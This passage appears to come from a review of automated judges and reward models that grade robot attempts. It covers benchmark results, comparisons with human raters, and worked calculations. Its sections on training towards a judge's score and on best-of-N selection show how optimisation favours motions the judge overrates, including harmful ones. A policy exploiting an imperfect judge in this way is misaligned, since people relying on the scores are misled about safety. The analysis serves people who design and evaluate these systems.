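Experiments with touch sensors suggest that cameras miss useful information about contact. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared policies that had a wrist camera with policies that had touch sensors instead. Both kept their other cameras. The touch sensors raised the success rate from 50.0% to 81.7% at retrieving an object from an opaque bag, from 33.3% to 46.7% at inserting a plug, and from 46.7% to 71.7% at wiping a whiteboard. Two of the three differences were statistically significant. The study tested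 policies, and a judge might need less detail than a policy, but the same contacts would be hidden from it.

Tian and colleagues argue that poor observability cannot fully explain why reward models overrate bad behaviour, because people evaluate the same behaviour accurately without feeling any forces. Their argument is convincing for the errors they illustrate. In one video a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl, and in another it spills nuts beside a plate. Both mistakes are visible, so the judges that gave high scores misinterpreted what the videos showed.

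The reply does not cover hidden forces. The human evaluators could inspect full logs, including the robot's actions, so they may have had more information than the judges. More importantly, Tian and colleagues use the human verdict as the correct answer. If a gripper squeezes too hard and neither the evaluator nor the judge notices, their comparison counts the two as agreeing.

Some forces can be inferred indirectly. *VISTA* (2026) describes earlier work that used external cameras to estimate force from the bending of specially designed grippers. *FD-VLA* (2026) presents a policy that generates force information from images and the robot's own state, without a force sensor. Both approaches depend on the force leaving a trace in the image or the robot's joints. Neither is a reason to expect that a camera-only judge can estimate how hard an ordinary gripper is pressing on someone's hand.

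### Training towards the score

Training a policy on a judge's scores can make harm more common even if the judge is asked the right question, has enough evidence, and correctly ranks good completions above harmful ones.

Developers often want a policy to earn higher scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. They can express this as maximising

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the judge's score, π₀ is the original policy and π is the new one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the original. β sets the penalty for moving, so a small β means strong optimisation.

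To find the best policy, group the attempts into outcomes. Outcome i has score r_i, an original share q_i and a new share p_i. The objective becomes:

Σ p_i r_i − β Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

The new shares must add up to 1, so the calculation needs a Lagrange multiplier μ to enforce that. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives:

r_i − β(ln(p_i/q_i) + 1) − μ = 0

The terms β and μ are the same for every outcome, so ln(p_i/q_i) equals r_i/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the solution:

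p_i = q_i e^(r_i/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q_j e^(r_j/β)

Training multiplies each outcome's share by e^(r_i/β), then divides by Z so the shares again add up to 1. The following hypothetical example uses β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good completion | 20% | 0.90 | 6.05 | 1.210 | 46% |
| Harmful completion | 10% | 0.85 | 5.47 | 0.547 | 21% |
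| Other failure | 70% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.855 | 33% |

Harmful completions have doubled, even though the judge scores them below good ones. They replaced some of the many failures that score only 0.10. A developer who counted every completion as a success would see the success rate rise from 30% to 67%.

Luo and colleagues give a rule for weak optimisation: an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Harmful completions average 0.85 and all attempts average 0.335, so by this rule harmful completions become more common. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained real policies on the drawer task. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this rule for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

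Stronger optimisation, which here means lowering β, eventually reduces harm in this example. At β = 0.1, other failures have almost vanished and harmful completions make up 23% of attempts. The policy can then improve its score only by replacing harmful completions with good ones, but the harmful share falls below its original 10% only when β is under about 0.033.

That recovery depends on every harmful completion scoring 0.85. Real scores vary, and the exponential gives the highest ones far more weight. Suppose the judge gives 0.1 to nine in ten harmful completions and 1.0 to the rest. Their average is 0.19, below the overall average, and at β = 0.5 their share falls from 10% to 8%. At β = 0.05 it rises to 27%, almost all of it from completions that scored 1.0. Comparing average scores would miss this rise, but the exact condition that Shapira and colleagues derive compares the averages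 of e^(r/β) instead. Their β is 1/β here.

Luo and colleagues point out that an outcome may compete with only some of the others, because a policy cannot always exchange one behaviour for another. If a robot must choose between a harmful and a good way of completing the task, and cannot turn its other failures into either, the relevant comparison is between the harmful way's score of 0.85 and the good way's 0.90, and harm becomes slightly less common. The formula also assumes that training only changes how often existing behaviours occur, but training can create new ones, including ways of earning a high score that nobody saw in the original policy.

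### Picking the highest-scoring motion

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, but it can also seek out the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge badly overrates 5% of the motions that a policy proposes, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that a pool of 16 candidates contains at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

If 5% of the motions a robot samples are overrated, it would execute one 5% of the time without a judge. If it instead samples 16 motions independently and executes the one the judge scores highest, that rises to 56%, assuming the overrated motions score higher than everything else. With the judge, the rate is 19% for a pool of four motions and 96% for a pool of 64.

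These figures are probably too high because they assume the judge's errors are independent. All the candidates come from one policy in one scene, so the errors are likely to cluster. Some pools would then contain several overrated motions and others none, which lowers the chance that a given pool contains any. But when every candidate in a pool is overrated in the same way, choosing again from that pool does not help.

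Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for how best-of-N selection changes a candidate's chance of being the robot's next motion. If ties are rare, that chance is multiplied by N·U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of possible candidates that score no higher than the given one. With N = 16, a motion at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never chosen. Safety therefore depends on how often harmful motions receive the judge's very highest scores, and the judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of that.

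Wan and colleagues regard ranking as a less demanding use of the score than training, because the policy produces the candidates without access to the score and errors average out. This argument is reasonable for comparing two policies over hundreds of attempts, but it does not apply to best-of-N selection, where the robot acts on the single highest-scoring candidate and errors do not average out.

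*RoboMonkey* (2025) tested how the number of candidate actions affects a judge's choice. For each of 1,000 recorded situations, the researchers generated up to 64 candidates and measured the error as the distance between the judge's choice and the recorded action. With V-GPS, a judge that learned the value of actions from existing data, the error started to grow above eight candidates. RoboMonkey's own judge kept improving up to 64, where its error was 21% lower than that of the policy's default action. More candidates therefore do not always lead to a worse choice. But the error reflects only the size of a deviation, so an action that moves the gripper towards a person can score the same as a harmless one.

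### What the proposed answers need

*Explicit safety terms* address the incomplete instruction. A developer can add the missing requirement to the judge's question, or subtract a penalty from the score when something harmful happens. In the training example, a penalty that reduced the score of every harmful completion from 0.85 to 0.10 would cut their share from 10% to about 6%. If the penalty applied to only half of them, their share would rise to 14%, because training would favour the unpenalised half. A safety term therefore needs a developer who anticipated the harm and a detector that works on the behaviour the policy will move towards.

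A model may not apply a requirement even when it is stated in words. In Tian and colleagues' lid video, the instruction told the robot not to hit the bowl, but all three judges they tested still gave high rewards. Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to a policy's prompt. A short version lowered the share of attempts with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4%, but success fell from 43.9% to 26.4%. A longer list of rules lowered violations to 65.1% and success to 6.9%. They describe this result as exploratory, and it may be better evidence of how that policy handles unfamiliar prompts than of how a judge would.

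*Formally specified rewards* replace the learned verdict with a rule that a program can check. Temporal logic suits robots because it can describe the order and duration of events. One of the rules in SafeManip is:

□(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased))

The box means "always" and U means "until", so the rule requires that whenever the robot holds an object, its grasp stays stable until it lets go. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that some monitors return only yes or no, while others return a number. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.10 metres gives a margin of 0.15, and closing at 0.30 metres gives −0.05. A policy can be trained directly on such a margin.

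The main requirement for a rule of this kind is that the program has the positions of the drawers. With those, the rule does not confuse the middle drawer with the upper one. Huang and colleagues' monitor uses 52 true-or-false statements about the scene, which it computes from exact positions, speeds and contacts in the simulator. On a real robot, sensors and perception models would have to estimate these values, so evidence could again be missing.

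Writing the rules correctly is also difficult. Taken literally, the grasp rule would count a robot as unsafe if the recording ended while the robot was still holding the object properly. It could also count an object slipping out of the gripper as an acceptable release. Huang and colleagues had to turn ten readable rules into 20 that were more detailed. Even these use no force threshold, and the collision rule ignores any contact that lasts a second or less, to avoid flagging harmless grazes, so it could miss a fast blow to a person.

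Huang and colleagues checked 100 of the monitor's verdicts on recordings of human-controlled robots, and a human reviewer agreed with all of them. The monitor had flagged 81 of these cases as violations and passed only 19, so the audit is good evidence that its alarms are genuine but weak evidence that it catches every violation. Tian and colleagues accept that formal rules are easier to debug and need less data, but note that such rules have been hard to extend to varied, open-world settings. They expect the rules to complement learned rewards.

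*Uncertainty estimates* would let a system discount a high score when the judge is likely to be wrong. A common method is conformal prediction, in which a developer runs the judge on attempts with known outcomes and records its errors. If the judge overrates quality by no more than 0.2 in 95% of these attempts, the developer can infer from a new score of 0.85 that the true quality is at least 0.65, and such inferences will be right about 95% of the time.

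Tian and colleagues object that data containing only successes cannot be used to measure how often a judge approves failures, so this method needs the bad examples that most training sets lack. It also requires new attempts to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Wan and colleagues explain that training a policy on the judge's score breaks this condition, because the policy shifts towards attempts that the judge scores wrongly. Choosing the highest-scoring of several motions can break it too. If the 5% of motions outside the margin also score highest, a robot that executes the best of 16 will choose one of them 56% of the time, so only 44% of the motions it executes will be within the margin, instead of the guaranteed 95%.

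Developers can recalibrate as the policy changes, but Wan and colleagues note that the guarantee then holds only in the long run. Each recalibration needs new attempts with trustworthy labels. For the painful handovers, those labels would have to come from a force sensor or the person whose fingers the robot squeezed.

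## Tests of whether judges can tell that a task was done

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by giving it recordings of attempts with known outcomes and comparing its verdicts with those outcomes. They don't need to run the robot again for each judge, so one set of recordings can test dozens of judges. The scores depend heavily on which recordings the researchers chose.

### One test across fourteen sources

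Developers have mostly tested each judge on recordings from a single collection, often the same one it was trained on. FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues published in September 2026, instead draws 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. The robots failed in 1,176 attempts and succeeded in 1,021. The tasks range from moving items between bins to fitting parts onto an assembly board.

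About three-quarters of the failures were unintentional. In most of the others, a person made a mistake on purpose or researchers altered the recording of a success. An altered recording may contain traces of the alteration, and a judge can score well by recognising them. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the labels that came with each source, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

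Each judge received the instruction and the recording and had to say whether the attempt succeeded. Judges that could not process video received 32 evenly spaced frames instead. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources. It leaves out REFLECT, which contains only failures.

| Judge | Specialised training | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0.77 |
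| Gemma-4-31B | None | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | None | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | None | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Grading attempts | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot tasks in general | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot tasks in general | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | None | 0.53 |
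| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 |

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong about one time in four, and its accuracy varied widely by source. It reached 0.90 on one set of staged failures but 0.60 on RH20T, a large collection of recordings in which people controlled the robots. It recognised 12 of REFLECT's 30 failures in one run and 17 in a second run with settings meant to make its answers more repeatable, so the figures for the smaller sources are rough.

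FailBench did not test any Claude model or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The best result among the 13 judges it tested was 0.77, and newer models may do better.

### What counts as success

FailBench reduces every outcome to yes or no, even where the source recorded more detail. In RH20T, one of its sources, operators rated each attempt from 0 to 9, with 0 for a robot fault, 1 for a missed goal and 2 to 9 for successes of varying quality. FailBench treats all ratings from 2 to 9 the same. In ArmnetBench, another source, operators could label an attempt successful, suboptimal or failed, and Navasardyan and colleagues excluded the suboptimal attempts because they considered them ambiguous.

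These choices suit a test of completion, but they remove most of the information about how well the robot behaved. A judge with perfect balanced accuracy could still approve every attempt in which the robot finished the task but hurt someone. One source, BotFails, partly avoids this problem because its attempts count as failures if any frame shows an anomaly, but people introduced those anomalies deliberately.

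### Contact, doubt and longer reasoning

The hardest real-world source was REASSEMBLE, in which people remotely controlled a robot arm to assemble and take apart small components. No judge exceeded 0.60 on its 124 recordings in the main test, and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. In the later, more repeatable run, Gemma-4-31B reached 0.61.

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to physical contact. Whether a peg is fully seated may show in only a few dozen pixels of an image that covers the whole workspace. They say the judges may also have lacked knowledge of this assembly board. They did not label every attempt by the kind of evidence needed to judge it, so their broader claim that contact matters more than the type of task is based on this source and the errors they examined. Four of the 14 sources recorded force or sound, but none of the judges received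 those signals.

The reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest judge whose reasoning could be inspected, suggests how errors arise. The model often identified a doubtful detail and then approved the attempt anyway. In one recording, an apple falls from the gripper on the way to a bowl and appears in none of the later frames, yet the model's reasoning described it as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, some grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. The model had all three views and answered "success".

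They describe this as a bias towards success when the evidence is ambiguous, but caution that they read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol. Not every judge shows this bias, since RoboFAC-7B rejected 28 of the 30 successes in its own source.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. This is evidence against the idea that it erred because it reasoned too briefly. More reasoning could still help, because difficult recordings could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. A direct test would give Gemma the same recordings with different limits on the length of its reasoning.

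Combining judges helped little, even though the 13 judges mostly made mistakes on different attempts. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55.

Cropping the images gave a similar gain without a second model. Gemini 3 Flash first looked at four frames and the instruction, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. It then judged the attempt from images cropped to that rectangle, except that images from moving cameras were not cropped. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

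Cropping raised accuracy by nearly 11 points on one simulated source but lowered it by 4.5 points on a set of real bin-picking attempts. On the assembly recordings, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the crop rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop reduced the benefit. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions, and it cannot add details that the original image lacks.

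### Motion, wrong destinations and lost results

A judge can often guess the outcome from cues that usually accompany success, such as purposeful movement or the passage of time. Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K in November 2026 to test judges on recordings where these cues are misleading. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling five types of real robot on 52 tasks. Some videos show the same attempt from different cameras.

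Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task. A program converted these marks into a reference score that rises when the robot makes progress and falls when it loses progress. Liang and colleagues then grouped difficult recordings into four *contrast suites*.

| Suite | Example | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot presses a switch that does not flip | Score it below an attempt that works |
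| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks over the shelf | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Missing decisive view | The camera cannot see into the drawer | Report that it cannot tell, or become less certain |

The study tested 27 judges. Nineteen were specialised, including versions of Robometer, RoboReward and Robo-Dopamine. Seven were general VLMs: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last was Jev 1.14, which chooses among fixed answers. These judges are much newer than FailBench's, though they don't include GPT-6 Astra or the newest flagship models available in December 2026.

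The best judges were fairly good at comparing whole attempts. On 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time. The figure was 75% for Jev 1.14 and the specialised Flora-Rewarder, and would have been 44% for random choice.

Liang and colleagues also counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites scored at least as high as the median successful attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, two other specialised judges. With only 34 attempts, the gap between 3% and 6% is a single attempt. The low figures also depend on using the median success as the threshold, which would reject about half of all successful attempts. A lower threshold could accept more of these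 failures.

Following an attempt from second to second was much harder. Liang and colleagues tested the general VLMs on this in two formats. In the *pair* format, a model saw two images taken one second apart and had to decide whether the second image was closer to the goal or further from it. In the *sequence* format, it saw images from the whole video and gave each one a completion percentage.

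With pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 36% of the moments when progress fell, but only 33% of the falls it reported were real. With sequences, 74% of the falls it reported were real, but it recognised only 24% of all real falls. A developer's choice between pairs and sequences can therefore affect both how often the model's reports are false alarms and how many setbacks it misses.

How often general VLMs recognised a fall in progress also depended on its cause. They did so far more often after drops and failed releases than they did overall. After wrong placements, they recognised between 4% and 35% of falls with pairs, and at most 6% with sequences. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, but Claude Opus 5.5's score keeps rising to full completion. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge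 checks the destination against the instruction. Judges face the same difficulty when a robot told to open the middle drawer opens the upper one.

Some specialised judges did better when the robot lost something it had achieved. Robometer recognised 55% of these setbacks and a recent version of Robo-Dopamine 68%, but RoboReward-4B recognised none. The evidence is limited because all 66 setbacks come from seven attempts. In one, the robot knocks over the shelf it has been placing books on. Liang and colleagues plotted nine judges' scores for this attempt. Five scores dropped to 0.05 or below, and two ended higher than before the shelf fell.

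A widely used measure of progress scores hides these problems because it calculates how closely a judge's scores rise with time during successful attempts. Using the elapsed time as the score, without the video, gets a perfect 1.000. RoboReward-4B scored 0.807 on this measure but recognised only 4% of all falls.

### When the camera misses the outcome

Of the 26 judges that could work from a single camera, 24 became less accurate at following progress when the view hid important evidence. Missing evidence can cause false rejections as well as false approvals. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera, which showed every step, and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer.

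Twenty-two videos showed nothing relevant to the task. When given pairs of images from these videos, six of the seven general VLMs reported progress at 55% to 99% of steps. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" and told the models to choose even when the images were ambiguous, so these answers are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they may appear. When given sequences, the same models could repeat a score, and they sensibly kept their scores almost constant. None of the 27 judges had a way to report that the view was insufficient, so the benchmark could not measure whether they would do so.

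Adding camera views can improve a judge's performance. When GPT-6.1 Sol received pairs of images from three synchronised cameras, its *macro-F1* increased from 0.635 to 0.727. This measure penalises both missed changes and false alarms, and gives rises and falls equal weight. Some specialised judges also improved, but Flora-Rewarder, which received all its views tiled into one image, did not.

In another test, Chen took 200 videos of attempts that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, and one person tried to label each as a success or a failure. About a third of them, 65 videos, were too unclear for that person to label. RoboJev was right about 126 of the other 135, or 93%, but that figure excludes its answers on the unclear videos. A developer who runs RoboJev on every recording will get a confident-looking probability for many of the unclear ones too.

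### Grades and rewordings

RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, tests whether judges can assign the right grade from 1 to 5. It has 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. About 1,000 come from RoboArena, and many of the others are artificial failures made from successful demonstrations.

Error here is the average distance between the judge's grade and the correct one. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error of the 22 models, at 0.665 grade points, and GPT-5 mini was second at 0.691. The error was 0.811 for GPT-5, 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model with robotics training. These models date from 2025, and newer ones might rank differently.

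No model was reliable on every source. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one collection and 1.491 on another, and RoboReward-8B reached 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. The average error also counts grading a failed attempt 5 instead of 3 the same as grading a perfect one 3 instead of 5, although only the first mistake puts a failure into a training set.

A judge that grades more accurately on average may not be better at telling success from failure. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward-8B from a general model and found that training lowered the average grade error from 0.892 to 0.665. But on FailBench's 100 recordings from RoboRewardBench, half with a grade of 5 and half with a grade of 2 or 3, both models had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.86. The two findings are compatible if much of the improvement in grade error came from distinguishing grades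 on the same side of the line between success and failure.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can turn a judge's verdict on the same recording from failure to success. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings, about nine per recording. The rewordings changed individual words, the sentence structure, or the way the instruction described the action and goal.

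Larger changes in wording caused more instability, and neither bigger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models trained on robot recordings were considerably more stable. Stability is useful only alongside accuracy, since a judge that rejected everything would be perfectly stable. But developers can easily use instability to detect errors, because if several wordings of one instruction produce different verdicts, at least one is wrong.

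### Why RoboJev's 95% does not contradict FailBench

RoboJev, a specialised judge, had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 recordings it had not seen in training. In FailBench, specialised judges mostly did worse than general ones, and the best judge of any kind reached only 0.77. Chen's results on a second set of recordings explain most of this difference.

The 268 recordings come from ArmnetBench and show the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. RoboJev's training included 1,388 other attempts from ArmnetBench. The second set contains 459 attempts from laboratories and robot set-ups that were not in RoboJev's robot training.

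| Judge | Images it received | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Unfamiliar set-ups, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames, plus final frames from other cameras | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, RoboJev's starting model | The same | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 frames | 92.5% | 74.4% |
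| Robometer-4B | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The comparison between RoboJev and its starting model is the most informative, because both received identical images. Specialised training added about seven points on the familiar robot, but on unfamiliar set-ups the difference between the two models was small and could be due to chance. On 80 attempts by the familiar robot at two tasks that RoboJev had not trained on, RoboJev was right 74 times and its starting model 73 times. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right 77 times, with fewer images.

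The SO-101 recordings also seem relatively easy, since four general models exceeded 90% from four frames each. FailBench's sample from ArmnetBench was harder for the judges it tested, and the best reached 0.78. That sample contains only attempts by the collection's most successful policy, whose failures may be less obvious. FailBench's judges were also older, and nobody has run the same judges on both samples.

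FailBench shows the same pattern as Chen's comparison. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each of the five failure detectors and graders with the general model it was built from. All five had lower average scores, though the difference was tiny for Guardian and FailSense. Guardian scored higher than its starting model on the two sources that its own developers had released (0.850 against 0.560 and 0.742 against 0.578), but lower across the other 11 sources (0.596 against 0.639).

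Some published scores were also less impressive than they looked. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on its developers' real-robot recordings, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well.

Specialised training may still be useful on unfamiliar set-ups. Robometer's low balanced accuracy in Chen's test comes partly from the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Its AUROC on the unfamiliar set-ups was 0.818, so its scores distinguished successes from failures much better than its yes-or-no verdicts did. In RRM-Bench-1K, where Liang and colleagues used its scores only to rank attempts, it was among the best judges. A developer with some labelled recordings from their own robot could use them to choose a better cut-off and to check whether the specialised judge is worth using on that robot.

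### What these error rates do to a training set

Suppose a developer uses a judge to filter 1,000 attempts, of which 300 succeeded and 700 failed. The judge is right about 85% of the successes and 69% of the failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the same as FailBench's best. It accepts 255 successes and 217 failures:

share of accepted attempts that failed = 217 / (255 + 217) ≈ 46%

The filter reduces the share of failures from 70% to 46%, but it also discards 45 successful attempts. A policy that imitates the accepted recordings would still learn from almost as many failures as successes.

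The next table repeats the calculation for other judges. The split of errors between successes and failures is hypothetical in every row. The third and fourth rows use RoboJev's approximate balanced accuracy on the SO-101 and on unfamiliar set-ups, and the last uses the best score on assembly in FailBench's main test.

| Successes judged correctly | Failures judged correctly | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among accepted attempts |
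|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 69% | 255 | 217 | 46% |
| 69% | 85% | 207 | 105 | 34% |
| 95% | 95% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 78% | 78% | 234 | 154 | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 180 | 280 | 61% |

The judges in the first two rows have the same balanced accuracy, but the stricter one accepts fewer than half as many failures. A bias towards "success" therefore makes a judge a worse filter, even when it does not lower balanced accuracy. If a stronger policy had succeeded in 700 of the 1,000 attempts, the judge in the first row would have accepted 595 successes and 93 failures, so only 14% of the accepted attempts would be failures.

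A developer can get cleaner data by keeping only the highest-scoring attempts. Liang and colleagues ranked the attempts in RRM-Bench-1K by each judge's final score and kept the top tenth. The share of kept attempts that were fully complete was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward-4B and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% in a random selection. However, this filter discards most of the good attempts. If 47% of attempts succeed, keeping only 10% of all attempts retains at most about a fifth of the successes.

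## Comparisons with people on whether a task was done well

Tests of task completion can rely on fixed facts, such as whether a drawer is open. But whether a robot handled a slice of bread gently enough is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers compare a judge's assessment with those of people who watched the same recording. In a 2024 comparison, one judge criticised almost every video, including the good ones. Newer judges more often miss faults that people noticed.

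### Critiques of household videos

Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, as a behaviour critic in January 2024. They arranged 175 videos of household tasks into 114 test cases. Each case has an instruction, one video that shows the task done well, and two that show it completed but with the same fault, such as bumping into a pot on the way. People listed the faults in the bad videos.

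The researchers took the faults from public robot videos, demonstration data sets and their own experience. For most of the videos, they filmed a person acting out the robot's part with a hand-held grabber that looks like a gripper, because this was easier and safer than using a robot. They then cropped out any sign of the person.

GPT-4V received up to 30 frames of a video, with instructions to list any undesirable behaviour and a note that there might be none. Its critiques identified 69% of the faults that people had listed (recall), and 62% of its critiques were valid (precision). A critique could be valid even if people had not listed the fault.

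GPT-4V also criticised 107 of the 114 good videos, almost always for something that had not happened. The table includes a second run, in which people told GPT-4V which events in its critiques were imaginary, and a test of Google's Gemini Pro, which could take only 16 frames.

| Critic | Good videos passed | Bad videos flagged | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 6% | 93% | 0.50 | 69% | 62% |
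| GPT-4V with perfect feedback | 98% | 78% | 0.88 | 63% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 72% | 43% | 0.57 | 18% | 45% |

GPT-4V did no better than chance at classifying behaviour as good or bad. Gemini Pro scored slightly higher on this, although its critiques were much less useful. GPT-4V's false alarms matter if a robot revises its behaviour until the critic reports no problems, because GPT-4V would nearly always report another problem.

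### Perception and knowledge

GPT-4V seems to have failed mostly because it could not see what had happened, rather than because it did not know which behaviour people dislike. Of its 262 critiques of bad videos, 116 at least partly described something that was not in the video. Only two misjudged whether a real event was a problem. In one of these, GPT-4V objected that a robot had released scissors above a table, where they might fall, although the person receiving them already had a firm grip.

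The feedback experiment supports this explanation. Once people had pointed out the imaginary events, nearly all the remaining critiques were valid. Recall fell because GPT-4V usually deleted a partly wrong critique instead of correcting it. The feedback only covered events GPT-4V had already mentioned, so it did not reveal faults the model had overlooked. An automatic perception system on a robot would also make its own mistakes.

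Guan and colleagues then replaced the videos with written narrations and asked GPT-4 which steps were undesirable. It found and explained the problem in 110 of the 114 cases, so the model seems to have had most of the knowledge it needed, at least for familiar household faults.

They caution that a narration supplies much of what a critic would otherwise have to work out from the video. One narration describes the gripper bumping into a pot of eggs and moving it closer to the edge of the table. A critic watching the video would have to detect the contact, notice that the pot had moved, and realise that this small movement mattered. The result of 110 out of 114 is good evidence that perception was the main obstacle, but it probably overstates how much of this knowledge a model could apply to a video.

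### Reward models and RoboArena's evaluators

Tian and colleagues tested whether reward models rank attempts in the same order as people do. They used 723 tasks from RoboArena, each with two to six attempts that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts with different scores, they checked whether the reward model also ranked the higher-scored attempt above the other, which random guessing would do half the time.

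Agreement between people and three learned judges (ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM, and Robo-Dopamine) ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 on the 427 pick-and-place tasks. It was in the low to middle 0.60s for turning objects and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. There were only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks, so those figures are less certain.

Tian and colleagues conclude that reward models systematically overrate behaviour that people would reject. The agreement figures alone cannot establish this, because a model can misrank a pair either by overrating the worse attempt or by underrating the better one. The figures also don't separate how well a task was done from whether it was completed, since RoboArena's evaluators used one scale for failure, partial success and full success.

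Each attempt's score was the sum of the judge's scores for every frame. This could also cause disagreement, because a sum can favour long attempts. For example, a robot that gets halfway and then hovers for ten frames at 0.5 scores 5 in total, while one that finishes in four frames, scoring 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, totals only 2.5.

The evidence of overrating comes mainly from individual videos, such as Tian and colleagues' videos of the lid and the spilled nuts. All three judges' scores kept rising as the lid hit the bowl, and those from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as the nuts spilled. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to put an onion in a pot but put in an egg. The correct grade was 1 out of 5, but RoboReward's two judges gave 4 and 5.

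These examples show that serious overrating happens, but not how often, because researchers chose them to illustrate the weaknesses of existing judges. *TrustRoboReward* also includes an example of underrating. Both RoboReward judges gave a 3 to the phrase "Pick up the yellow cup", which correctly described what a robot was doing and deserved a 5.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

GPT-4V reported faults that weren't there, while the later reward models missed real ones. The two studies differed in the task as well as the models. GPT-4V was asked to find undesirable behaviour, whereas ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine estimate progress, and their input includes no instruction to look for faults.

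GVL is a less clear case. Its prompt instructed the model to give each frame a reward from 0 to 100, and to lower it for unsafe behaviour. The prompt also included a warning not to "hallucinate failures", which may have made the model less likely to report doubtful ones. The frames were shuffled, and the model was told to score each one independently. A frame from after the lid hit the bowl may show only the lid on the table, which leaves little basis for deducting anything for the collision.

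The prompt does not explain everything, however. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4V and Gemini Pro the same task, one flagged nearly every video while the other missed most of the faults. The models received different numbers of frames, which may have contributed, but the models themselves probably behaved differently too.

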